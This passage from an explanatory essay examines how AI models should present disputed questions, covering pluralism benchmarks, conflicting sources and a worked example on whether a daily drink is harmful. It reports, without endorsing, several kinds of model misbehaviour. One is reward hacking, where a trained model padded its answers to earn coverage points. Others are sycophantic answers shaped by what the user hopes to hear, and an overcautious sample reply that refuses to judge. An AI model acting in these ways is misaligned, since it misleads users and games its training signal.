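| No, with the trials and the reason parents see an effect | 65% | 90% |
| The evidence is evenly divided | 70% | 70% |

Only the last answer satisfies both sides equally, and it is false balance. The rule works better if the model first discards inaccurate answers, since approval can't make up for getting the trials wrong, and then uses approval to choose among the rest. It would then pick the second answer, which is as accurate as the first and much more acceptable to the people it contradicts.

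### Should a model state its own view?

OpenAI has become more willing to let its models draw conclusions. Its first Model Spec, from May 2024, included a rule against trying to change anyone's mind. When a user claimed that the Earth was flat, the approved reply gave the scientific consensus but added that everyone was entitled to their own beliefs. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes one complaint: "If information changes someone's mind, that is a feature." It partly agrees, but says the model should still avoid persuasion where possible and be open about it when it is trying to persuade.

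The best argument for stating a view is that omitting it can mislead. If a model has 75% credence in a natural origin of COVID-19 but gives both hypotheses equal space, it creates false balance, and Koehler's experiment suggests that adding the exact figure may not fully correct this. The model has also already weighed the evidence to write its answer, and the user usually has less time and knowledge to do so.

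A model that declines to give an opinion can still influence people through the facts it selects. OpenAI's 2025 rules count selective emphasis and omission as forms of steering. If a model states its conclusion and explains it, the user at least knows which answer it favors and can look for what it left out.

The main argument against this is that models can change people's minds with inaccurate claims. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested how persuasive models were on political issues with almost 77,000 people. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Users who know that a chatbot is arguing for a position may still be persuaded by bad arguments, so a label isn't enough protection.

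But Hackenburg and colleagues had instructed their models to persuade. A one-sentence conclusion at the end of an answer probably has less effect than a whole conversation designed to change someone's mind. It also isn't a problem if people change their minds because of accurate evidence. A parent who stops blaming sugar after reading about the trials has been well served, and a much larger shift in opinion would also be good if the evidence supported it.

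A harder objection to answer is that a model gives the same view to a great many people. Newspaper columnists who misjudge the evidence on COVID-19 will probably make different mistakes, but if a popular model misjudges it, millions of users may make the same mistake, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation. Gao and Xiao saw something similar when 34 of 35 agents built on OpenAI models chose to count shares. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues against concentrating control of AI in a few hands, and a handful of companies deciding what their models conclude about disputed subjects would be an example of that.

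This objection is strongest for moral and political questions. A model that declines to say whether taxes should rise withholds no fact about taxation, and users can apply their own values. On a factual question, withholding the conclusion deprives users of information. A company can instead reduce the risk of shared mistakes by having the model state its confidence, name the evidence that would change its answer and describe the best case for the other side. On taxes, the model could estimate how much a tax rise would reduce investment and leave the user to decide whether the revenue is worth it.

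## Measuring whether models report the range of reasonable answers

OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to present several views when informed people disagree. To test this, researchers need a list of the views that belong in an answer and a way to compare the answer with the list. An answer has what researchers call Overton pluralism if it includes all the reasonable views on a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society finds acceptable at a given time.

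Overton pluralism is a property of a single answer. Researchers also study whether a model, over many answers, gives each view as often as people hold it, and whether it can argue from whichever view a user requests. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, found 29 papers that test at least one of these properties against data on real people's views, but only four of the 29 test Overton pluralism.

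### Coverage and validity

An answer can leave out reasonable views or include unreasonable ones, so Wu and Bodhwani recommend two measures:

coverage = reasonable views in the answer / all reasonable views

validity = reasonable views in the answer / all views in the answer

In symbols, with H for the set of reasonable views and M for the set of views in the model's answer:

coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H|

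validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|

Suppose archaeologists hold five defensible views about why people abandoned an ancient city. A model gives four explanations. Three are among the five views, and the fourth, a curse, is not. Coverage is 3/5 and validity is 3/4.

If the model then adds six guesses and one matches another of the archaeologists' views, coverage rises to 4/5 and validity falls to 4/10. An extra view can raise coverage but never lower it, so a developer who measures only coverage will reward padding. Testers also have to count paraphrases of the same view only once. If the model repeated its three good explanations in other words and each repetition counted, validity would rise from 3/4 to 6/7, although the answer contained nothing new.

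### How OvertonBench works

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,208 people in the United States whether models' answers represented their views. The sample matched the population's mix of ages, sexes, ethnic groups and party loyalties. Each person took three of the benchmark's 60 questions, so about 60 people answered each one.

Participants wrote a short answer, then read answers from eight models and rated how well each one represented their view, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). They also read at least ten other participants' answers and voted on whether they agreed with each. A program grouped people who had voted alike, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues treated each group as holding one viewpoint.

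A model's answer covers a viewpoint if the people who hold that viewpoint rate the answer at least 4 on average. Coverage for a question is the share of viewpoints that the answer covers, and the model's overall score is its average coverage across the questions.

On gun control, for example, the program found six viewpoints. An answer that covers two of them has a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33. But about 61% of participants held one of those two, that stricter laws would reduce violence, and about 5% held the other, a mixed position. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it, so this answer scores 0.66.

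### What the models scored

The eight models, all from 2024 or 2025, scored between 0.35 (Google's Gemma 3) and 0.42 (DeepSeek V3), and only Gemma 3 differed significantly from the average. A model that covered exactly one viewpoint per question would have scored 0.17. On the weighted version, a model that satisfied only the largest group on each question would have scored 0.52, and seven of the eight models scored lower.

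These scores don't show that the models left out most of what people think. On gun control, seven of the eight models were scored as covering none of the six viewpoints, but their answers very likely included some views that people in the sample held. People probably found their own view in a sentence or two among several others and gave the answer a 3. The benchmark measures whether people feel represented, so an answer that describes six positions fairly may leave all six groups feeling only partly represented.

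For the same reason, a perfect score may be out of reach. Poole-Dayan and colleagues calculated that the score would be 0.69 if a viewpoint counted as covered whenever any of the eight models covered it. But that figure combines eight separate answers, and nobody knows whether one answer of readable length could satisfy all those groups.

The number of viewpoints also depends on how finely the program divides people. It found 17 viewpoints on defunding the police among about 60 participants. One of the four viewpoints on diversity programmes had a weight of 1.7%, which is a single person. The groups aren't arbitrary, since people approved of 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from other groups. But the 49% approval also means that some of the viewpoints must overlap a good deal.

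To score new models without collecting more human ratings, Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict the ratings that people would give on the 15 political questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the human and predicted scores, but they replaced only one model's ratings at a time and kept the human ratings for the other seven, so most of the ranking could not change much. Comparing all eight predicted scores with the eight human ones gives a rank correlation of only about 0.26, mainly because Gemini ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first and people ranked it seventh. The predicted scores for three newer models (0.35 for Grok 4, 0.33 for GPT-5.1 and 0.19 for Gemini 3 Pro) are therefore rough guesses.

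### Coverage and political neutrality

The 15 political questions come from an earlier project in which Sean Westwood and colleagues showed people pairs of answers and asked about the answers' political slant. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared the two projects' results for the seven models they share. Models with more neutral answers tended to cover fewer viewpoints, with a correlation of −0.41. OpenAI's o4-mini covered the most viewpoints on these questions but ranked as the second most slanted model in the earlier project.

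One plausible explanation is that a bland, centrist answer avoids offending readers but represents hardly anyone's views. An answer that states several positions forcefully may seem biased to readers who dislike some of them. But with only seven models, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would appear about 36% of the time even if coverage and neutrality were unrelated. The result shows that a neutral answer needn't be complete, but not that developers have to give up one quality to get the other.

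### Popular views and reasonable answers

Most OvertonBench questions are about values, such as "Should family always stick together?" A few are factual, such as "Are there aliens?" and "Does social media cause harm to young people?", and the benchmark's method has a serious weakness when applied to these.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues take their definition of a reasonable answer from Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, who introduced Overton pluralism in 2024. An answer is reasonable if there is "suggestive, but inconclusive, evidence" for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. The second condition suits questions of value, but on factual questions it counts popular mistakes as reasonable. For example, a response that correctly rejected the belief that sugar makes children hyperactive would lose points for omitting a view many parents hold.

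Collecting views from a different crowd doesn't solve this. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) split comments from about 1,200 Reddit threads into single claims and checked how many a model's answer covered. A reviewer objected that Reddit users are disproportionately male and politically unrepresentative. Mundada and colleagues agreed to present the results as specific to Reddit, but even a perfectly representative crowd would only show what people believe.

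For a factual question, the list of reasonable answers should come from people who have studied the evidence, and the tester should remove any view that depends on a known mistake. This is harder than running a survey, because the tester also has to judge the evidence, and testers may reasonably disagree about what to remove.

Even with a good list, coverage doesn't measure how much weight an answer gives each view. An answer that gave both proposed origins of COVID-19 equal weight would have full coverage and full validity despite its false balance. It would be better to also ask the model for a probability and check whether it falls within the reasonable range.

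Mundada and colleagues did find that models covered fewer views once the user had revealed a belief, a problem that also matters for factual questions. Stating a belief was enough to cause this, whereas the models in UNESCO's climate study changed their answers only after users objected. Users who stated a belief would have had no way of knowing which views the answer omitted.

### When sources conflict

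Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, and the pages they find may contradict one another. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, argue that the right response depends on the reason for the contradiction. They collected 458 questions with search results for each, and trained annotators sorted the questions by type of conflict. The table gives the share of suitable responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash when it had only the question and the pages, and when the researchers also told it the type:

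| Search results | Example | Suitable response | Not told the type | Told the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly | 78% | 90% |
| Give compatible answers to a vague question | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Combine the answers | 83% | 95% |
| Contain conflicting opinions or research findings | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? | Summarise the views neutrally | 36% | 88% |
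| Include outdated or false information | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | Give the current, reliable answer | 74% | 80% |

The model did much worse on conflicting opinions and findings than on anything else, though it improved greatly when it was given the type of conflict. It could write a suitable answer but often failed to detect that the question needed one.

Models aren't good at identifying the type. The best one Cattan and colleagues tested was right 65% of the time. Even so, when the pages contained conflicting opinions or findings, asking Gemini to name the type before answering raised its share of suitable responses from 36% to 73%. When the pages agreed, the share fell slightly, from 78% to 75%.

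Cattan and colleagues also read 40 of the unsuitable responses. When opinions or findings conflicted, the model gave only one view or leaned heavily towards one. When the pages agreed, or some were merely out of date, it often hedged or listed several possible answers. Simply telling the model to hedge more, or to hedge less, would therefore make one of these problems worse.

But some of those one-sided responses may have been good answers. The benchmark requires a neutral summary whenever findings conflict, and one of its examples is whether paracetamol works better than a placebo. If the trials on such a question favour one answer by three to one, a careful response should lean that way, but the benchmark might count it as a failure. The low score for conflicting views reflects real omissions, but it may also reflect sound judgments about the evidence.

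### Chatbots compared with web search

A person who reads several web pages about a topic may see more claims than one who asks a chatbot. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured the difference with 27 language models and 155 topics, such as nuclear weapons and the Berlin Wall. They gave each model 200 differently worded requests about each topic, broke the answers into about 70 million separate claims, and grouped claims that meant the same thing. For comparison, they did the same with up to 40 pages from a Google search.

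Their measure of variety comes from ecology, where researchers use it to compare the number of species in different places. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of all claims that fall into each group, then:

diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If four claims are equally common, the diversity is 4. If one makes up 70% and the others 10% each, the diversity is about 2.6, because a reader will mostly see the same claim.

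Models that answered from memory had an average diversity of about 940. Giving them search results raised it to about 1,600, and the web pages scored 3,110. Even the best model, GPT-5, scored only 2,621. But diversity had risen over time in most model families, and small models produced more varied claims than large ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more and so fall back on the same material.

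The claims also had a national slant. On country-specific topics, the models' English answers matched the English Wikipedia better than the local-language one for five of the eight countries tested. They did not match the local-language Wikipedia better for any country.

A low score isn't necessarily a fault. The measure counts false claims as well as true ones, so a web page that blames the Sun for global warming adds to the diversity of the search results. The comparison also pools 200 answers, while most users read one, and pooled results are limited evidence about single answers. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* finds that training a model to be helpful makes its answers to the same question more alike but also longer, and that one long answer often contains what the model would have spread across several shorter ones before this training.

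### Giving everyone the same answer

If a question has several reasonable answers and a model always gives the same one, each user gets a reasonable answer, but users as a group get a narrower range of answers than if they had asked different people.

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues found this pattern in medicine in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026). They wrote 50 cases in which a doctor has to choose between two acceptable recommendations, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or letting the patient go home. In 24 of the cases, neither option had the support of more than 70% of a panel of 25 physicians. They gave each case ten times to each of 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases, and it was no less consistent where the physicians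 were split. The models often mentioned considerations on both sides but still made the same recommendation.

These are mostly disagreements about values, which a model could handle by asking what matters most to the patient. But the answer to a factual question doesn't depend on the user's priorities.

A model that varies its answers in proportion to their probability is less accurate than one that always favors the most probable answer, though varying them might seem fairer. Take a model with a credence of 75% in an animal origin for COVID-19. If it tells every user that an animal origin is more likely, it has a 75% chance of favoring the true origin. If it instead names an animal origin to three-quarters of users and a laboratory to the rest, each user's chance of hearing the true origin is 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%. It is better for the model to give everyone the same answer, with both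 hypotheses and its 75% credence included.

Removing disagreement between users is still a problem. If the jurors Nora and Paul had both asked a model that shared Nora's prior, both would have gotten 71%, and neither would have had a reason to discuss how strong a motive debt is. A model can prevent this by reporting which assumption its number depends on and what the number would be under another reasonable assumption.

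Using more than one model also helps. Chandak and colleagues found that the 12 models favoured considerably different values, and that most fell within the physicians' range. Patients who consulted different models would therefore get some of the variety they now get from different doctors.

### Training a model to cover more views

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to include more views without being asked to. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program scores each one, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. An answer could earn up to 1.5 points for covering a list of reference views, up to 0.3 for making its views distinct from one another, and up to 0.2 for following a set format.

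The program matched each view in the answer with at most one reference view. Without that rule, a vague sentence about fairness could have counted as a match for several reference views that mentioned fairness.

The table compares OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model, before and after this training. Every model except the trained one was instructed to give several perspectives. The first score, out of 100, measures how well answers express the reference views on new prompts of the kind used in training. The second uses OvertonBench's questions, with a language model instead of the human raters.

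| Model | Prompts like those in training | OvertonBench questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 27.3 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 47.2 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2 | 0.44 |

The small model improved on both tests, but it beat GPT-5.4 only on prompts like those it was trained on. Some of that advantage probably comes from learning how the reference views are usually phrased.

Fu and colleagues also trained a model without the points for distinctness. After about 20 training steps, its answers began to grow longer and longer, but its final coverage was no better than with those points. The model was padding its answers, which earned it coverage points. Restoring the points for distinctness kept the length stable and raised the share of distinct views from about 90% to 98%.

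But a model could add five unsupported views without losing points under this scoring, as long as they differed from one another. The reference views also came from a language model, which suggested the values at stake in everyday situations, and people later reviewed its suggestions. Using the method for factual questions would require a reference list based on evidence and a penalty for views that aren't on it.

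## How to answer a user who asks whether a daily drink is harmful

Two official reviews of moderate drinking seem to contradict each other, so a model can't answer this question just by repeating the official view. The US government commissioned both to help it write the dietary guidelines it issued in January 2026. In December 2024, the National Academies, which advise the government on science, reported that moderate drinkers were less likely to die than people who had never drunk alcohol. A month later, six scientists working for a federal committee on underage drinking reported in a draft that the risk of dying from alcohol begins at low levels of drinking.

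### What the two reviews found

The National Academies' *Review of Evidence on Alcohol and Health* (2025) defines moderate drinking as up to two drinks a day for men and one for women. A US drink contains 14 grams of alcohol, about as much as a can of beer or a small glass of wine. The committee pooled eight studies with 572,421 participants and found that moderate drinkers had a 16% lower risk of death from any cause than people who had never drunk. They also had an 18% lower risk of death from cardiovascular disease and a 10% higher risk of breast cancer. The committee had moderate certainty in all three findings, which by its definition means that future studies could change them.

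*Scientific Findings of the Alcohol Intake & Health Study* (Shield, Keyes and colleagues, 2025), the federal draft, estimated the lifetime risk of dying because of alcohol at 1 in 1,000 for people who have more than 7 drinks a week and 1 in 100 for people who have more than 9. At one drink a day, both men and women had higher risks of cirrhosis, injuries and cancers of the mouth and oesophagus, but a lower risk of the most common type of stroke.

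These results conflict less than they seem to. The federal draft also contains estimates of the net number of deaths alcohol causes per 1,000 people, where a negative number means that alcohol prevents more deaths than it causes:

| Drinks per week | Men (95% interval) | Women (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −16 (−47 to 11) | −15 (−34 to 6) |
| 7 | 2 (−29 to 29) | 0.2 (−19 to 22) |
| 14 | 39 (10 to 70) | 41 (18 to 63) |

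Two drinks a day are clearly harmful on these figures. At one a day, the best estimate is close to no effect, and the interval includes both substantial benefit and substantial harm, so "1 in 1,000" sounds far more precise than it is. At one drink a week, the best estimate is a benefit.

The final version came out in a journal in June 2026. Drug Policy Facts' *Moderate Alcohol Consumption Associated With Increased Risk Of Mortality And Morbidity* quotes its conclusion that there was "no protective net effect" at any level of drinking. In *Have Another Drink!*, the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb calls the study's title and conclusion deceiving. His criticism is reasonable on the draft's figures, because an interval from −47 to 11 doesn't rule out a benefit, though it doesn't establish one either.

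The total for one drink a day also combines opposite effects at different ages. Before age 70, alcohol causes about 7 extra deaths per 1,000 men and 5 per 1,000 women. After 70, it appears to prevent about 5 deaths per 1,000 in each group, though those estimates are very uncertain.

### Why they disagree

Many older studies compared drinkers with everyone who didn't drink, including people who had quit because they were ill. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 lifelong abstainers and 20 in every 1,000 former drinkers die each year. If a fifth of non-drinkers are former drinkers, 12 in every 1,000 non-drinkers die. Moderate drinkers who die at the same rate as lifelong abstainers will then seem to have a 17% lower risk.

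Both reviews tried to avoid this by comparing drinkers with lifelong abstainers, so the choice of comparison group doesn't directly explain their disagreement. But the way the National Academies enforced that choice affected which studies they used. They excluded every study that mixed the two kinds of non-drinker, and for deaths they considered only studies published from 2019 to 2023, which left eight of the 17,404 articles their search had found. Shield and colleagues used 56 systematic reviews, many covering older studies, and had panels of experts choose the best risk estimate for each disease.

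In *Alcohol's harm is likely underestimated and its benefits inflated*, Stockwell, Priore and Im (2025) argue that the National Academies' rule was too strict for cancer, where it left only 23 articles. Most of the excluded studies had found a higher cancer risk among light drinkers, even though the sick quitters should have hidden it. Stockwell and Priore work at the institute directed by Timothy Naimi, one of the six federal scientists, but their argument doesn't depend on that connection, and they also criticise the federal draft.

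The reviews also counted different deaths. The National Academies counted deaths from all causes, so it didn't have to decide what killed each person, and its totals include effects nobody has discovered yet. But those totals also reflect any other difference between drinkers and abstainers that affects mortality. Moderate drinkers tend to have higher incomes and better healthcare. The eight studies adjusted for social and economic factors, but the committee still had concerns about bias in all of them.

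A rough calculation supports those concerns. Cardiovascular disease causes about 30% of American deaths, so an 18% reduction in cardiovascular deaths would reduce total deaths by only about 5%. Unless moderate drinking also prevents many deaths from other causes, most of the 16% reduction needs another explanation.

Shield and colleagues counted only deaths from conditions that alcohol is known to affect. This removes a lot of irrelevant variation, but the result depends on the risk estimate for each condition, especially heart disease. According to Stockwell and colleagues, the federal scientists and a Canadian panel took their heart disease estimates from the same paper but chose different models from it. Because of this choice, which most readers would never notice, the two panels got different answers, as the football analysts did. The Canadians set low-risk drinking at two drinks a week,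 and the federal scientists set it at about six.

### Which way the evidence leans

Ned Calonge, who chaired the National Academies committee, says in Healio's *How safe is it to drink alcohol?* (2025) that there is no debate about the harms of heavy or binge drinking. Both reviews report that even moderate drinking raises the risk of breast cancer. They differ mainly over whether a benefit to the heart outweighs such harms.

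*Health effects associated with alcohol consumption* (Dai, Nicholson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 843 studies of 20 diseases. At 10 grams of alcohol a day, a little less than one US drink, the risk of bowel cancer was 17% higher and that of breast cancer 13% higher. The risk of heart disease was 8% lower, but the uncertainty interval ran from 19% lower to 5% higher. The paper rated the strength of the evidence out of five stars, giving three for bowel cancer, two for breast cancer and one for heart disease. It also found modest, two-star evidence of lower risks of diabetes and dementia.

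Genetic studies give another reason to doubt the benefit. Some people inherit gene variants that make them drink less. These variants don't depend on income or earlier illness, so comparing people with and without them removes much of the usual bias. Shield and colleagues report that such studies find no protection against heart disease, stroke or diabetes at low levels of drinking. Most of the variants only slightly affect how much people drink, so the studies could miss a modest benefit. But the federal draft's near-zero total for one drink a day already includes an assumed 13% lower risk of heart disease. If that benefit isn't real, the total shifts towards harm.

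A credence of about 75% that a daily drink does more harm than good to a typical adult therefore seems sensible, and anything from 60% to 90% seems reasonable. Any harm is probably small. OncoDaily (2025) reports figures from the US Surgeon General's advisory, which put a woman's lifetime risk of an alcohol-related cancer at 16.5% if she has less than one drink a week and 19% if she has one a day. (Healio (2025) gave the lower group as less than one drink per *day*, a slip that a model searching the web could easily repeat.)

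The final *Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030* advise people to "consume less alcohol for better overall health" and list groups who should avoid it completely, including pregnant women and people taking medicines that interact with alcohol, but they settle none of this. They also drop the previous edition's daily limits. AASLD (2026) explains why the American Association for the Study of Liver Diseases objected to that change. Naimi welcomed the message that less is better but said that people need a number.

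Both reviews also drew accusations of bias. Ungar and Swenson (2026), in *A Biden-era study told Americans to drink less alcohol*, report that a congressional committee called the federal study "fraught with bias". They also report that the official who led the study accused the government of sidelining it, which the health department denies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that some members of the National Academies panel had financial ties to the alcohol industry. A model can mention these accusations if the user asks about them, but they don't show which estimate is right.

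### Does the question have one meaning?

Suppose Elena asks a chatbot whether a daily drink is harmful. She adds that she has a glass of red wine with dinner and has read that it's good for the heart. The model needs to work out what she is asking before it weighs the evidence.

Her glass may hold more than one standard drink. A large glass of wine (250 ml at 13% alcohol) contains about 26 grams of alcohol, nearly two US drinks, and the federal estimates for one and two drinks a day are very different. Her drinking pattern matters too, because seven drinks every Saturday also average one a day. In studies that Shield and colleagues cite, moderate drinkers who never binged had a 36% lower risk of heart disease than lifelong abstainers, but those who drank the same average amount and sometimes binged did not have a lower risk.

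The type of drink might matter too. The American College of Cardiology's *The Health Impacts of Alcohol Depend on What You Drink* (2026) describes a study of more than 340,000 British adults in which low to moderate wine drinking carried less risk than similar amounts of beer, cider or spirits. But wine drinkers may differ from beer drinkers in many other ways, and Shield and colleagues think the amount of alcohol is probably what matters.

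The answer may also depend on Elena's age. According to *The Unfinished Debate on Wine and Other Alcoholic Beverages*, the Global Burden of Disease project concluded in 2018 that the safest amount of alcohol was zero, but in 2022 it gave different answers for different ages, because older people have more heart disease, which alcohol is thought to help prevent. That revision depends on the same doubtful heart benefit.

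This kind of ambiguity is common. *AmbigQA* (Min et al., 2020) found that more than half of the questions sampled from Google searches had more than one reasonable reading. For example, a film's release date might mean its premiere or the day it reached cinemas. Chatbots have tended to pick one reading without asking which the user meant. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh et al., 2025) found that language models talking with people were only about a third as likely to ask for clarification as people talking with each other.

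Training may be part of the reason models answer an ambiguous question instead of asking what the user meant. People who rate a model's replies usually see one turn at a time, and a complete answer looks better than a clarifying question. Michael Zhang, Bradley Knox and Eunsol Choi instead simulated the user's response and the model's next answer, and had raters judge the first reply by how the conversation turned out. Models trained on these ratings scored 5% better at answering the question users had meant.

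However, a model shouldn't always ask for clarification. In *Clarify When Necessary* (2023), Zhang and Choi had a model generate several replies the user might give to a clarifying question, and ask the question only if those replies varied a lot. When the model could ask for clarification on only 10% of questions, choosing them this way improved its answers twice as much as choosing them at random.

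Users may reply differently to a clarifying question, but that alone isn't quite enough reason to ask it, because the answer may be much the same whatever they say. The model should ask first if the readings lead to very different answers and it can't cover them briefly. If Elena had asked whether she could drink while taking her tablets, the model would have to ask which tablets. Since she asked whether a daily drink is harmful, it can state what size of glass it assumes and mention the main exceptions. If 5 users in 100 are pregnant or take a medicine that interacts with alcohol, the model can warn all five in one sentence without making the other 95 answer a question first.

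### Five answers to Elena

The shortest answer is a bare verdict:

> Yes. No amount of alcohol is safe.

Elena can act on this answer at once, and it is correct that cancer risk rises even at low levels of drinking. But the answer doesn't distinguish one small glass a day from a bottle a day, and it doesn't mention any disagreement. If she then reads about the National Academies' review, she won't be able to tell whether the answer took it into account.

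A cautious model might refuse to judge:

> Experts disagree about this, so I can't say whether it's harmful. Please speak to your doctor.

The model left out the cancer risk, which both reviews accept, so Elena might conclude that scientists know nothing useful about alcohol. A doctor who knows her medical history could give better advice, but would still have to rely on the same conflicting reviews.

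Listing the views does better on information:

Some researchers have found that moderate drinkers live longer than people who never drink, while others have found that even one drink a day raises the risk of cancer and other diseases.

Every sentence is accurate, but the answer creates a false balance by presenting a doubtful benefit and a fairly well-established harm as equally well supported. Elena also can't tell what the researchers disagree about, because both findings could be true. Alcohol could cause some cancers and still reduce deaths overall.

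Elena would probably enjoy this answer most:

> A major 2024 review found that moderate drinkers had a 16% lower risk of death than people who never drink, and fewer deaths from heart disease. A glass of wine with dinner can be part of a healthy lifestyle.

The figures are correct and bear directly on what she had read. But the model chose them because they are what she hoped to hear, and it left out the same review's finding on breast cancer. If the model would have quoted the federal study had she said she wanted a reason to give up wine, her hopes are determining the answer.

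A structured answer takes more space:

> A daily drink is probably harmful, but only slightly if your glass is small (150 ml). Researchers broadly agree that it raises the risk of some cancers, including breast cancer, but they disagree about its effect on the heart. A 2024 National Academies review found fewer deaths among moderate drinkers than among people who never drank, but moderate drinkers also tend to be richer and get better healthcare, and genetic studies haven't found a benefit. I wouldn't drink wine for heart health, and I think there's about a 75% chance that a daily drink does more harm than good. For a woman, going from less than one drink a week to one a day raises the lifetime risk of an alcohol-related cancer from about 16.5% to 19%. A large glass counts as nearly two drinks, and at that level the harm is much clearer. You have more reason to cut down if breast cancer runs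 in your family. If you're pregnant, it's safest not to drink at all, and if you take any medicine, it's a good idea to check with a pharmacist.

This answer gives Elena the conclusion first, then explains what researchers agree on, what they dispute, and why. The 75% applies only to the disputed balance of harm and benefit, so she can't mistake it for doubt about cancer. She can also disagree sensibly with the answer. If she thinks the National Academies adjusted well enough for income, she should give the benefit more weight.

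This answer has faults too. The 75% is a judgment, not a study's finding, and another careful writer might have said 65%. The answer is also nearly five times as long as the even list, so she may not reach the warning about medicines at the end. If the conversation shows that she takes medication, the model should move that warning to the top.

### What readers do with stated uncertainty

Whether the structured answer helps depends on how people respond to expressions of doubt. Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao, Mihaela Vorvoreanu and colleagues tested this in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024) by asking 404 people medical questions. Some could see replies from a fictional AI search engine, which were sometimes wrong. When the replies began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and answered more questions correctly, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong replies.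 Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. This is a reason to write "I'd put the chance at about 75%" instead of "the evidence is uncertain".

A model can express too much uncertainty. For their 2025 paper *Confronting verbalized uncertainty*, Zhengtao Xu, Tianqi Song and Yi-Chieh Lee had 156 people play the word-guessing game Codenames with help from a model that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. People trusted the model most, were most satisfied and played best when it expressed a medium amount. A word game is very different from a health decision, but the result suggests that users will trust a model less and be less satisfied with it if it hedges every sentence.

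General warnings about AI mistakes work poorly. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson gave 400 people a model's advice on logic problems or numerical estimates. They tested three ways of discouraging blind trust, including adding a disclaimer and highlighting the uncertain parts of the advice. These made people less likely to follow bad advice, but also less likely to follow good advice, so people generally didn't get better at judging when to follow the model. Ending every health answer with a reminder that AI can make mistakes probably has the same drawback.

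An answer's length and sources also affect how much readers trust it. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025) that people overestimated how often models were right, and that longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to match the model's own confidence helped people judge the answers better. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers from a model, while sources made them rely less on the wrong ones. The structured answer should therefore link to the National Academies' review as well as name it.

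People seem to trust a figure almost as much when it comes with a numerical range. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website, and published the results as *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). Giving a range around a figure, such as an unemployment rate, reduced trust slightly or not at all. Saying in words that the figure was uncertain reduced it more.

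Disagreement among experts is harder to communicate. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed experiments on scientific uncertainty in 2020 and found that disagreement was the only kind of uncertainty that consistently had negative effects on readers. Rebekah Nagler's 2014 survey, which is closer to Elena's case, found that people who had seen more contradictory news about the health effects of wine, coffee, fish and vitamins were more confused about nutrition. Confused people were also more inclined to ignore nutrition advice. The survey can't show that the news caused the confusion, but its findings are a good reason to start with what experts agree on.

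None of these studies tested whether explaining *why* experts disagree prevents the damage, so the case for that part of the structured answer rests more on argument than on evidence. The experiments with language models also used tasks with known answers, so researchers could count how often people were right to trust the model, which nobody can yet do for a daily drink.

### Users who want one short answer

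Elena asked a simple question and may not want two paragraphs. She has to decide whether to pour the wine, and a 75% credence isn't enough to settle that. Steyvers and colleagues' result is another reason to keep the answer short, since a long one may give her more confidence than the evidence justifies.

But a short answer doesn't have to be a bare verdict:

> A daily drink is probably a little harmful, because it raises the risk of some cancers. The benefit to the heart is doubtful. I recommend not drinking at all if you're pregnant, and checking first if you take medication.

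This answer is slightly shorter than the even list, and it gives a direction, a rough strength and a reason. It doesn't explain the dispute, but the model can do that if she wants. If she insists on one word, "probably" is more accurate than "yes".

For most users, the model should give something like this short version first and keep the rest for those who ask. It should add detail without being asked if the detail could change what the user does. If Elena had written that she pours a large glass, or that her mother had breast cancer, the short version would leave out the information most relevant to her.
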